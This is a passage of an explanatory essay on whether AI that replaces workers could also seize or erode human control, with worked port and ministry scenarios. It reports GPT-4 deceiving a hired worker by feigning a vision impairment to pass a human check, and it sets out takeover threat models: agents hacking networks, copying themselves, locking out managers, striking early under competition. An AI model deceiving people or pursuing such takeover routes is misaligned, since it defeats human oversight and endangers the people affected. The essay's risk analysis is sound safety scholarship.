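In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, distinguish ability from power, which they define as the capacity to change one's surroundings. People get much of their power from technology and institutions, and AI can add to it as earlier tools did. To become powerful, a clever system therefore also needs access, equipment and authority, which it must be given or obtain itself.

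Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly. After a laboratory announces a new method, companies have to build products around it, and other organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganise buildings and production. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, managers have further reasons to wait. A system would normally have to perform well on minor decisions before anyone trusted it with major ones.

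In the meantime, ordinary engineering can keep people in control. Operators can monitor what a system does, give it only the access its task requires, and install cut-offs that automatically stop it when it behaves abnormally. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. Like LeCun, they offer more support for the claim that people will keep control than for the claim that AI will soon displace workers.

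Their argument doesn't depend on AI staying below human level, so it supports the labour-only case even if LeCun is wrong about ability. It is weakest on the pace of adoption. Hospitals and factories may be slow to adopt AI, but AI developers use their own newest systems immediately and often give them access to computers and code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the fastest adopters.

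A related argument is that intelligence doesn't supply physical resources. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski illustrated it in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, by imagining the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking's far greater intelligence would not have helped, because he could not pick up the cat. An AI system likewise has no body with which to secure the electricity and hardware it needs. If people cut its power supply, it could not restore the power by planning alone.

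But a system that can't act physically may be able to get a person to act for it. In one test described by Brookings, researchers told GPT-4 to get past a website's check for human users by hiring a person to do it. The model pretended to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. This is a long way from controlling a power station, but it shows that a system can use money and persuasion to get physical or human help. A system that already operates machinery doesn't need that help to act physically.

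### What unequal species do to each other

People who fear superintelligence often point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans, who are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

A broader argument from biology is that very unequal species usually coexist without disaster. Some benefit each other, as Ethiopian wolves and gelada monkeys seem to. The wolves could easily eat young geladas but mostly leave them alone, apparently because they catch rodents more easily among the monkeys. The monkeys may gain protection from other predators. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but they mostly keep apart because avoidance is easier than fighting. People and plankton barely interact, at least from the human point of view.

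The argument was meant for AI that is more capable than people. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to trade with or avoid one, so ability alone is no reason to expect destruction. If AI is weaker than people, the case for peace looks stronger, because attacking a more powerful opponent is usually a bad idea.

People could, however, avoid catastrophe and still lose control. A pet cat may live comfortably, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it can breed, and people could end up in the same position. AI systems could also cause harm without intending to, as people did when they wiped out many rainforest species. Unlike plankton, AI agents work inside human companies and use the same money, electricity and computer networks as people do, so their activities are likely to interfere with people's.

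### Why taking a job is easier than taking power

An employer can replace a worker one task at a time. If a system writes good invoices but handles complaints badly, the company can automate the invoices and leave the complaints to its staff. Managers can also rearrange the work to suit the system, check its output and correct its mistakes. The workers may object, but no one keeps changing the invoices to make the system fail.

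To take control, an AI system would have to overcome people who are trying to stop it. It might have to break into computers, hide from investigators, obtain money, persuade or threaten officials and protect its electricity supply. Its opponents could target whichever of these it did worst. A weakness that would make an employer spend a few hours checking the system's work could therefore end a takeover attempt.

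Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each task. A company that gives it 1,000 separate tasks will get about 800 good results. Staff still have to find and redo the other 200, but the company may need far fewer staff. If the same system has to complete ten steps in a row to seize power, its chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If people notice and cut its chance at each step to 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to about one in a thousand.

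This is the best reason to expect AI to threaten jobs before it threatens control. But the calculation holds only if every step is necessary, success at one step does not make the next easier, and the system gets only one try. A system that could fail unnoticed and start again would be much more likely to succeed.

### Keeping AI weak on purpose

Some researchers have proposed intentionally limiting AI systems' abilities to make them safer. In *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy suggest limiting a system's computing power and memory, or restricting it on particular tasks so that it does no better than a person. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy treat "artificial stupidity" as one of two competing long-term approaches to AI safety. These proposals and the labour-only case share the idea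 that people can manage a system whose abilities are roughly human or weaker.

Current systems are much better at some tasks than others, which makes such a cap hard to design. A cap on a system's average score would allow it to be superhuman at breaking into computers if it was poor enough at something else. A cap on every ability would solve that problem, but it would also remove much of what customers pay for, since even a calculator is better than people at arithmetic.

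Carlsmith also argues that developers have strong incentives to make their leading systems more capable, so any safety method that relies on keeping them weak may soon be obsolete. He suggests that limited systems might still be useful for a time if researchers could use them to find safety methods that work for stronger ones.

### The six assumptions

The labour-only case needs six assumptions:

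1. Taking control requires human-level ability across the board.
2. Large numbers, high speed and copying do not make up for weaker ability.
3. People can take back the authority they have delegated to AI systems.
4. People who lose their jobs keep their political and economic power.
5. The operators of these systems contain them competently.
6. The systems stay below human level and do not hasten the arrival of stronger ones.

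If one of these assumptions is false, the argument no longer rules out people losing control, though that doesn't mean they will. An imaginary port gives its crane schedules, customs forms and freight bookings to AI agents, which are worse than its staff at most things but far cheaper, and dismisses 900 of its 1,000 planners and clerks. If all six assumptions hold, 900 people need new jobs, but the managers can stop the agents whenever they like.

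Taking control may not require every human ability. The agents might be unable to judge whether a container is damaged or comfort an angry customer, but if they are excellent at breaking into computers, they could lock the managers out of the port's network despite these weaknesses. Carlsmith, though interested in limiting capabilities, similarly warns that even a specialised system could spread widely if it were highly skilled at hacking and copying itself.

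Agents may not need to be excellent if there are enough of them. Suppose one agent has an 11 per cent chance of getting through the port's defences, as in the ten-step calculation. If ten copies each make one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody reacts to the failures. Good security staff would react, so whether the second assumption holds depends partly on how quickly they notice the failures.

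The port could also lose control without a break-in. After five years, nobody there remembers how to schedule ships by hand, and the old software no longer runs. The managers can still switch the agents off, but that would stop deliveries of food and fuel to the whole region. So they keep the agents running even when they dislike the agents' decisions, and in practice they can no longer take back the authority they delegated.

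Without the assumption about political and economic power, the problem extends beyond the port. Dockworkers can pressure a government by striking, and the government collects tax on their wages. If AI does nearly all the work in ports and everywhere else, strikes disrupt little and wages bring in little tax, so the government has less reason to listen to the people who lost their jobs. At first, a few owners may still control the machines, so most people lose power but not everyone does. The loss of control becomes wider if the owners and officials also hand their decisions to AI.

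Competent containment could limit the harm even if some of the other assumptions are false. If the port's engineers kept the agents away from every system they didn't need, even agents skilled at hacking might do little harm. But if the engineers left a test network connected to the internet by mistake, agents that should have been easy to contain could get out. LeCun's own account of 2026 is a problem for the labour-only case. He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, the incidents were preventable, as he says, but the people responsible for preventing them lacked the necessary competence.

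Finally, the port's agents might be harmless this year but not next year. The supplier could replace them with a stronger model in a routine update, or use the current agents to help write their successor. The managers would then be relying on safety checks designed for a weaker system. LeCun expects the change to be gradual, but he is also trying to bring it about. According to Dina, his company AMI has raised a reported $1 billion to build AI that understands the physical world the way a child or an animal does. He has argued that nobody needs to worry partly because AI lacks this ability, and that reason will no longer apply to AMI's systems if the company succeeds.

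## The case that seizing control takes only some human abilities

The first assumption of the labour-only case is that an AI system needs human-level ability in all areas to take control. People who reject it argue that a contest for power depends on particular abilities, as other contests do. A bank robber, for example, has to get past locks, alarms and guards, but doesn't need unrelated skills such as cooking.

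On this view, "human level" is only a stand-in for the abilities a system would need to seize control. A system that matched people at everything would have those abilities, but so could a system that was worse than people at many other things. The second case is likely because AI improves unevenly. By the time a system reaches human level in the last ability it needs, it will probably be far above human level in some of the others and still below it in many that it doesn't need.

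An AI system's lack of an ability is therefore reassuring only if a takeover requires that ability or one that usually accompanies it. A system that can't fold laundry might still be able to take over a company's network, but one that can't follow a plan for more than an hour would have much more trouble. LeCun's argument is stronger than a general claim that AI is "below human level" because he names abilities that a takeover seems to require, such as planning and lasting memory. But games show that an AI system can sometimes do a necessary task differently from the way humans do it.

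### How chess and Go programs won

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match that *Man vs machine* (Dunham, 2016) compares with AI's later success at Go. Grandmasters can look at a position and quickly see which few moves deserve attention. Deep Blue lacked that judgement and evaluated positions with a much cruder formula, but it could examine about 200 million of them per second. Its win showed that a computer could beat a grandmaster without having a grandmaster's judgement.

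Strength in one ability can't always make up for weakness in another. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes the AI researcher Toby Walsh's objection that a dog, however fast it thinks, will never beat a decent chess player. Deep Blue's speed helped only because its programmers had given it the rules and a way to judge positions. Speed would similarly be of little help to an AI system with no understanding of how governments or companies work.

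Go programs are a stranger example, because they beat champions but lack an ability that beginners can learn. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and they capture a group of stones by surrounding it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an attacking program by having it play KataGo repeatedly. It learned to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before it lost the ring.

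KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best human players, but the attacking program won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At 10 million positions, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The attacking program was not a good Go player and lost to human amateurs.

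People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the study's authors, learned it from records of the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Others used the same method to beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

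ELF OpenGo beat Go champions even though it couldn't reliably notice when a large group of stones was in danger, because its opponents didn't know to test this. Before these results, a list of the abilities needed to beat a champion would surely have included that one. An AI system might likewise win a contest for power despite a serious weakness if people didn't find the weakness in time.

### Using an AI system's weaknesses against it

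The Go results also give defenders some hope, because a person who knows about a weakness can beat a system that is much stronger overall. Such weaknesses can also be hard to remove. KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring attack to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also trained their own version of KataGo over nine rounds, in which it and an attacker took turns adapting to each other. The old attacks mostly stopped working, but new ones succeeded.

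| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained against the ring attack, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Trained against the ring attack, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained further, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

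Several different attackers produced these results. The one that won 91 per cent of its games used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Most of the others used variations on the ring so similar that a human player would find them about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too.

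In a struggle for power, people might find an AI system's weakness harder to exploit. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this flaw. Wang and colleagues found it by running KataGo as often as they liked and using about 14 per cent as much computing power as it took to train KataGo. People facing a hostile AI system might have no chance to practise against it. The company that built the system could look for weaknesses before releasing it, but the search would have to be thorough, and the system might behave differently outside the tests.

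An AI system with less general ability than humans might also succeed by exploiting a weakness in their defences, such as a gap in their computer security. One program played Go worse than an amateur, yet it regularly beat a superhuman Go program because it had learned to exploit that program's particular flaw.

Everitt and colleagues take a different view of general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They argue that when two agents of significantly different intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. This supports the labour-only case as long as people remain more intelligent in that sense. The Go attacker is a limited exception, because it had trained against a particular opponent and was weak against others. But a single exception like this could be enough for people to lose control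 if it occurred somewhere important.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it can't show which abilities a contest for control of society would require. Carlsmith proposes three conditions for the kind of AI system he thinks could pose this danger.

The system must have advanced capability, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. It must also be capable of agentic planning, which means making plans based on a model of the world and carrying them out to achieve its objectives. And it must have strategic awareness, meaning its plans reflect with reasonable accuracy what it could gain by acquiring and keeping power over people.

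AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, meets only the planning condition. It plans its moves, but it models only the game, so it can't consider what would happen if someone switched it off. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request counts as a planner in Carlsmith's sense only if it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

Planning and strategic awareness matter because a malfunctioning system that meets all three conditions might work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which spreads but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up. A system that isn't seeking power can still do serious damage, but the damage is easier to limit because the system won't try to keep its power when people intervene.

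Carlsmith says explicitly that the conditions don't require "human-level AI" or AGI. A system could meet them without being able to drive a car, recognise a face or find food behind a wall. But they are still demanding. Hacking as well as an ordinary professional would not be enough for advanced capability. Strategic awareness requires the system to answer certain questions about as well as people can, such as what would happen if it resisted being turned off. If LeCun is right that current AI can't plan and has no model of the world, it fails two of the three conditions.

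Carlsmith deliberately made the conditions broad enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. He says he has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. The more precise threshold he favours is much higher, requiring machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he doesn't think AI has to reach that level to be dangerous. His conditions are therefore better for deciding which systems to examine closely than for deciding which ones could take over.

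### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, made a similar argument in a book chapter that he summarises in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). Much of the earlier writing about AI risk followed a single story, in which a system becomes superintelligent, escapes from its developers and takes over the world. Sotala points out that superintelligence matters in this story only because writers assume it includes the abilities needed for a takeover. A system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it seemed stupid in most respects.

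He calls such abilities crucial capabilities and focuses on three that could cause great damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. According to the abstract of *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, they could emerge at any stage between narrow AI and superintelligence. How much skill an AI needs to be dangerous depends on the world's defences. A system that could cause a disaster in a country with poor network security might do little damage in one with good security.

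Sotala also distinguishes two levels of advantage. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough for complete world domination. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which Sotala defines as serious worldwide harm with at least ten million deaths. An AI system might cause such a catastrophe long before it could rule the world.

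The word "disjunctive" in the chapter's title refers to the fact that there are several possible routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. Sotala sorts them by the answers to five questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How great is the AI's advantage? | Decisive or major |
| How capable must it be before it stops cooperating? | Anything from slightly to extremely capable |
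| Where does its power come from? | Rapid improvement of one system or a group, crucial capabilities, or a gradual shift of power to AI |
| How does it become free to act? | It escapes, people release it, or it stays confined but people always follow its advice |
| How many AI systems are involved? | One or several |

Competition between AI systems could push one to act before it is ready. For example, a system might have a 5 per cent chance of seizing power today and a 20 per cent chance if it prepares for another year. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will strike first during that year, waiting cuts its overall chance to 2 per cent. If its only goal is power, it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail. Sotala warns that such attempts could do catastrophic damage before people stopped them.

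The concept of a major strategic advantage extends the argument to weaker systems partly by changing the outcome from takeover to catastrophe. Ten million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in history, but people could still regain control afterwards, and they might never have lost it if someone had caused the disaster by deliberate misuse. Showing that a system could cause such a disaster would not prove that it could take over. Sotala answers that one catastrophe may make another more likely, because damaged institutions would be less able to coordinate and plan, and so less able to deal with the next AI system that got out of control.

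### The gap between capability and control

Because danger depends on defences as well as on ability, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the two directly. Their paper, dated October 2026, describes a "capability-control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) is what an AI system can do at time *t* that has serious consequences in a particular setting. C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt the system. The gap between them, G, can grow even if the AI system stays the same. For example, if a company dismisses the engineers who understand its AI agents, C_control falls and G rises.

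Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has a common unit for capability and control, so the subtraction in their formula is only a way of organising the comparison. They give no threshold at which the gap becomes dangerous, and no probability of disaster. A growing gap may be harmless if safeguards were strong to begin with, and a shrinking one may still be too large.

A single number could also hide the weakness that matters most. Suppose a company rates its AI agents' capability at 50 points and its control over them at 30, a gap of 20. A year later the scores are 60 and 45, so the gap has shrunk to 15. But if all the improvement in control came from closer monitoring of the agents' emails, and the agents can now delete the company's backups, the company may be in more danger than before. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend separate assessments for different kinds of failure.

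Some proponents of this view conclude that AI could create serious problems of control without surpassing people in every field. Specialised abilities, widespread use or influence over important decisions could be enough. They also warn that this doesn't show that current or moderately capable systems could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. Anyone claiming that would have to explain how the harm would spread, why safeguards would fail and why people could not recover.

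### Keeping power after seizing it

An AI system that seized power would then have to keep it. It would need electricity, replacement parts and working networks for years, while people looked for ways to remove it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it may require being safe from all existing and future attacks. A system that was brilliant at hacking but poor at everything else might be able to shut down a country's power grid but not to govern the country, or even to keep its own computers running.

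An AI system that had seized control might pay or threaten people to do the work it couldn't do itself, as human rulers do. But depending on them would leave it vulnerable to strikes, sabotage and deception, and managing them would take considerable social skill. It would be safer if it could use its time in power to gain the abilities it lacked, perhaps by getting people to build better machines.

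This objection convincingly counters the idea that one narrow skill would be enough for a lasting takeover. It is much less reassuring about a temporary loss of control, since a system that held power for only a week could still do irreparable damage. It also doesn't show that keeping power takes every human ability. Managing a workforce and maintaining equipment are broad tasks, but people have many abilities that neither task requires.

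### Whether abilities come as a package

The stand-in argument matters less in practice if dangerous abilities arrive only with general competence. General-purpose models have tended to improve at many things at once. GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. If skill at strategy always came with human-level ability in other areas, "human level" would be a reasonable warning sign.

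GPT-5 scored very unevenly on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is evidence against such a close connection across all abilities. Similar abilities may still develop together. Planning, persuasion and hacking all involve predicting how an opponent will respond, so training for one might improve the others.

If seizing control takes only some human abilities, AI's remaining weaknesses may not keep it safe. Companies would like AI that can run a large business, which involves long-term strategy, negotiation, computer security and getting people to cooperate. A system trained for this work could acquire many of the abilities it needs to compete for power, even if it remained very bad at other tasks, such as housework.

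Specialisation might, however, make seizing control harder. Triathletes rarely beat the best swimmers, cyclists and runners at their own sports, because they divide their training between all three. If AI works similarly, the best hacker, negotiator and planner may be three different systems. Seizing power would then require them to work together, which could give people more chances to notice and intervene.

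### Competition from other AI systems

The outcome of a contest depends on how strong a system is compared with its opponents. The computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 would lose to a program on an ordinary phone today. Similarly, an AI system that could break into most of today's networks might fail if defenders had equally capable AI to find and fix the weaknesses first. A system trying to seize power might have to overcome thousands of other AI systems as well as people.

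Defenders may have AI systems too, which is a good reason not to treat any fixed level of hacking or persuasion as enough for a takeover. But to stop an attack, those systems would have to be in the right places, have permission to act and remain on people's side. They might also share the attacker's blind spots, or one another's, in which case many of them could miss the same attack. The ring attack, discovered by attacking only KataGo, also worked against at least four other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

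Competition could also give people useful warnings. If pressure from rivals leads weak systems to act too early, most of their attempts to seize control should fail, and people could respond by improving security or restricting AI. How much this helped would depend on how much damage the failed attempts did and how quickly people learned from them.

### Finding out which abilities are necessary

Researchers could test some of these claims by removing one ability at a time from an AI agent. They might have the agent try to take over a simulated company's isolated computer network while a human team defends it, then repeat the exercise without its long-term memory, its ability to interpret images or its ability to message staff. If the agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent to zero without memory, and no workaround restored it, memory would be necessary to win that contest. If the rate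 fell only to 55 per cent, poor memory would do little to stop the agent from winning.

Researchers should also run the test both with defenders who know the agent's weaknesses and with defenders who don't. Comparing the results would show how much this knowledge helps, and whether defenders can discover the weaknesses quickly enough on their own. To find out which abilities develop together, researchers could check across many models whether those that improve at planning also improve at persuasion and hacking.

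If an agent with major gaps in its abilities clearly succeeded in an exercise, that would show that winning in that setting did not require human-level ability in every area. Repeated failures would be harder to interpret, because a different agent might find another way to win. Short exercises would also provide little evidence about keeping power for years. History may be a better guide to that, especially cases in which small groups seized a government without knowing how to run one.

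## The case that displacing labour can itself cost people control

People could also lose control without any AI system seizing it. The labour-only case assumes that workers who lose their jobs keep their political and economic power, and that people can take back any authority they delegate to AI systems. If those assumptions are wrong, replacing workers could itself weaken human control, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

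*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest version of this argument. Kulveit gives a shorter version in a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, where he argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people mostly because people are useful to them, so they will probably serve people less well once human thinking is no longer useful.

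### Why institutions respond to people

Companies need people to make things and to buy them. In the United States, household spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, and about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and civil servants. Even a dictator must avoid giving orders so unpopular that the army refuses to carry them out.

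People use some of their influence deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or boycotting a company. They also have influence without trying, because institutions have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

Some researchers make a similar argument about culture. In the past, an idea or custom could spread only if people passed it on, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and spread most writing, music and video, an idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

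### How AI could weaken people's influence

AI gives institutions another way to get work done, so workers lose the leverage that strikes and taxes gave the dockworkers in the port example. They also have less to spend, so companies have less reason to cater to them. Automated surveillance and weapons could let a government manage with fewer police officers and soldiers, leaving fewer people who might refuse an order.

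Competition makes it hard to hold back from delegating decisions to AI. A company that has a person review every decision may be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. If customers and investors prefer the rival, the cautious company has to change or lose business. Governments face similar pressure from other countries, particularly in military technology. A manager or general could therefore believe that everyone is delegating too much and still have good reason to delegate more.

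Expectations can speed this up. If students think AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer of them will train as accountants. Companies will then find it harder to hire accountants and will depend more on AI, even if it turns out to be worse at the job than expected.

Laws and taxes could slow the process, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying against them. A remedy can also create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people would rely on the government instead of an employer, and the government would no longer need money from them.

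In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be richer than they are today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. At worst, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford basic goods, which could even lead to human extinction. The argument relies on theory and historical parallels, so it explains how people might lose influence better than it shows how likely this is or how long it would take.

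### When the figures improve but the results don't

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a related problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers can most easily train AI on goals they can measure, so he expected it to become much better at achieving those goals than at giving people what they really want. For example, a police department can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. If the department told an AI system to reduce crime, the system might discourage victims from reporting crimes.

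People could correct one such fault if they noticed it. But if the same thing happened in companies, schools and ministries at once, the figures might look excellent while people gradually lost the ability to tell whether their lives were getting better. Christiano called this a "slow-rolling catastrophe", a phrase Kulveit and colleagues quote. Nobody would gain the control that people lost. Managers and officials would still give orders, but those orders would increasingly affect only the figures.

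### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a natural resource rather than from taxing its people, so its rulers have little financial reason to build schools or help people start businesses. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies would have similar incentives if AI could replace workers. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people to run the industry, the army and the government.

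The history of oil states is more mixed than this comparison suggests. Drago and Laine themselves cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept the wealth. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers share more when they fear a revolt. Norway avoided the problem, but it was already a stable democracy with an efficient civil service when it found oil.

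Drago and Laine answer that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts much less of a threat to rulers. Their argument is therefore most convincing for dictatorships. In a strong democracy, leaders might have the same financial incentive to neglect people, but voters could remove them for it.

If Drago and Laine are right, most people will lose power to governments, large companies and the owners of AI. Those groups would still control the AI systems, at least for a while.

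### Replacing soldiers and officials

Tom Davidson and colleagues describe a more sudden danger in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They argue that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. At present, according to a summary of the paper, even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. A general who orders troops to surround parliament can't be sure they will obey, but he would have less to worry about if the troops were machines that obeyed only him.

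Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects. These people might order an AI workforce loyal to them personally, hide such loyalty in systems others trust, or keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

A coup of this kind would be deliberate misuse of AI rather than an AI takeover. The plotters would still control their AI, and everyone else would lose control to them. Automation would have made the coup easier by removing the people whose refusal could have stopped it.

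### How much ability this takes

The four accounts differ in who loses control and in how capable they assume AI will be.

| Account | Who loses control | Who gains it | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Eventually, almost everyone | Institutions that AI runs, with no person really in charge | Compete with people at nearly all mental work |
| Christiano | Anyone who relies on the figures | Nobody | Achieve goals that people can measure |
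| Drago and Laine | Most people | Governments, companies and owners of AI | Replace nearly all workers |
| Forethought | Everyone outside a small group | Political, military or AI-company leaders | Beat top experts at the skills needed to seize power |

Most of these accounts assume very capable AI. The systems in Forethought's report could be poor at unrelated tasks, but they outdo the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. Drago and Laine imagine AI replacing nearly all workers, which AI that was clearly worse than people at many kinds of mental work could not do. Anyone who uses these accounts to argue that weaker AI threatens human control therefore has to show that a weaker version of the mechanism could still work.

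AI that is less capable than people could probably still displace them, because employers compare cost as well as quality. Kulveit and colleagues note that people already use AI for stories, songs and pictures that don't always match the best human work, because it is cheap and can suit individual tastes. People can also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win business even though their work reflects human values less well, the shift away from human values could begin while AI still needs human help.

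The loss of influence would be uneven, though. AI that can write reports but not repair power lines would reduce the bargaining power of office workers and might increase that of electricians, nurses and soldiers, whose cooperation governments would still need. Weaker AI could therefore shift power between groups of people long before it took power away from people as a whole.

### A ministry that automates 80 per cent of its decisions

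An imaginary ministry decides a million benefit claims a year. It employs 1,000 caseworkers, who each earn $60,000 and decide 1,000 claims, so a decision costs $60. Caseworkers get 3 per cent of claims wrong, and each mistake costs $500 to correct. An AI system costs $2 per claim but gets 5 per cent wrong.

If the ministry includes the cost of mistakes, a decision by a caseworker costs an average of 60 + 0.03 × 500 = $75, and a decision by the AI system costs 2 + 0.05 × 500 = $27. The AI system makes more mistakes but saves $48 per claim. It would still be cheaper if it got 14 per cent of claims wrong, nearly five times the human rate. The ministry therefore gives it 80 per cent of the claims, keeps 200 caseworkers for the rest and employs 20 more people to check the system's decisions.

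If checking a claim takes half as long as deciding it, the 20 checkers can review 40,000 of the 800,000 automated decisions each year. With a random sample of that size, the ministry could estimate the system's error rate very accurately. But the checkers would catch only about 2,000 of the 40,000 mistakes the system makes each year. The other 38,000 would stand unless claimants noticed them and appealed.

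Automation also leaves fewer people who can refuse an improper order. A minister who wanted to reject valid claims from one region would once have needed hundreds of caseworkers to cooperate. Now an engineer could do it for most claims by changing the AI system's instructions. The engineer might refuse, and so might the system if its developers had trained it to, but the minister could look for a more obedient engineer or a different system.

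The minister can legally switch the system off at any time, but doing so today would leave about 67,000 claims undecided every month. Replacing it would take 800 more caseworkers, at $48 million a year in salaries. If hiring and training them took a year, the ministry could keep the system running until they were ready. It could therefore take back its authority with a year's notice, but not in an emergency.

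Returning the work to human caseworkers becomes harder the longer the ministry waits. Six months after the change, many of the old caseworkers might return. After ten years, the 200 who stayed might be the only people who still knew how to decide a claim. They could train others, which is a good reason not to automate every decision. But if the AI system had taken all the easy claims, new caseworkers would have no simple ones to learn on.

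If a bank that had automated its loan decisions went back to paying people $75 per decision while its rivals still paid $27 for automated ones, it would have to charge more or accept lower profits. A regulator could solve this by making every bank switch back at once, although foreign banks might still have an advantage.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that whole economies could end up like the port in the earlier example, unable to remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. The imaginary ministry is far from that point. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The ministry has a way to restore it, although each year of delay makes that more expensive.

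### Whether ownership and votes would protect people

Davidson also wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the most detailed critiques of the gradual disempowerment argument. He accepts that people might stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own companies, land and AI systems. The income from AI would go to those owners, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people.

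Davidson therefore expects extreme inequality between people rather than a loss of power by everyone. He thinks all people could lose power even if AI reliably did what its developers intended, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This guess comes from notes he calls "very rough".

Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it, and that a person can have formal authority without real power. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, for example, but the King has little say in how the government spends them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, similarly imagined people as the official owners of an enormous machine economy that they neither run nor contribute to. He added that people might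 still keep their property, since keeping them alive would be very cheap.

Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II. That sounds more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence. The monarchy's history shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is weak evidence that the power will disappear without a fight.

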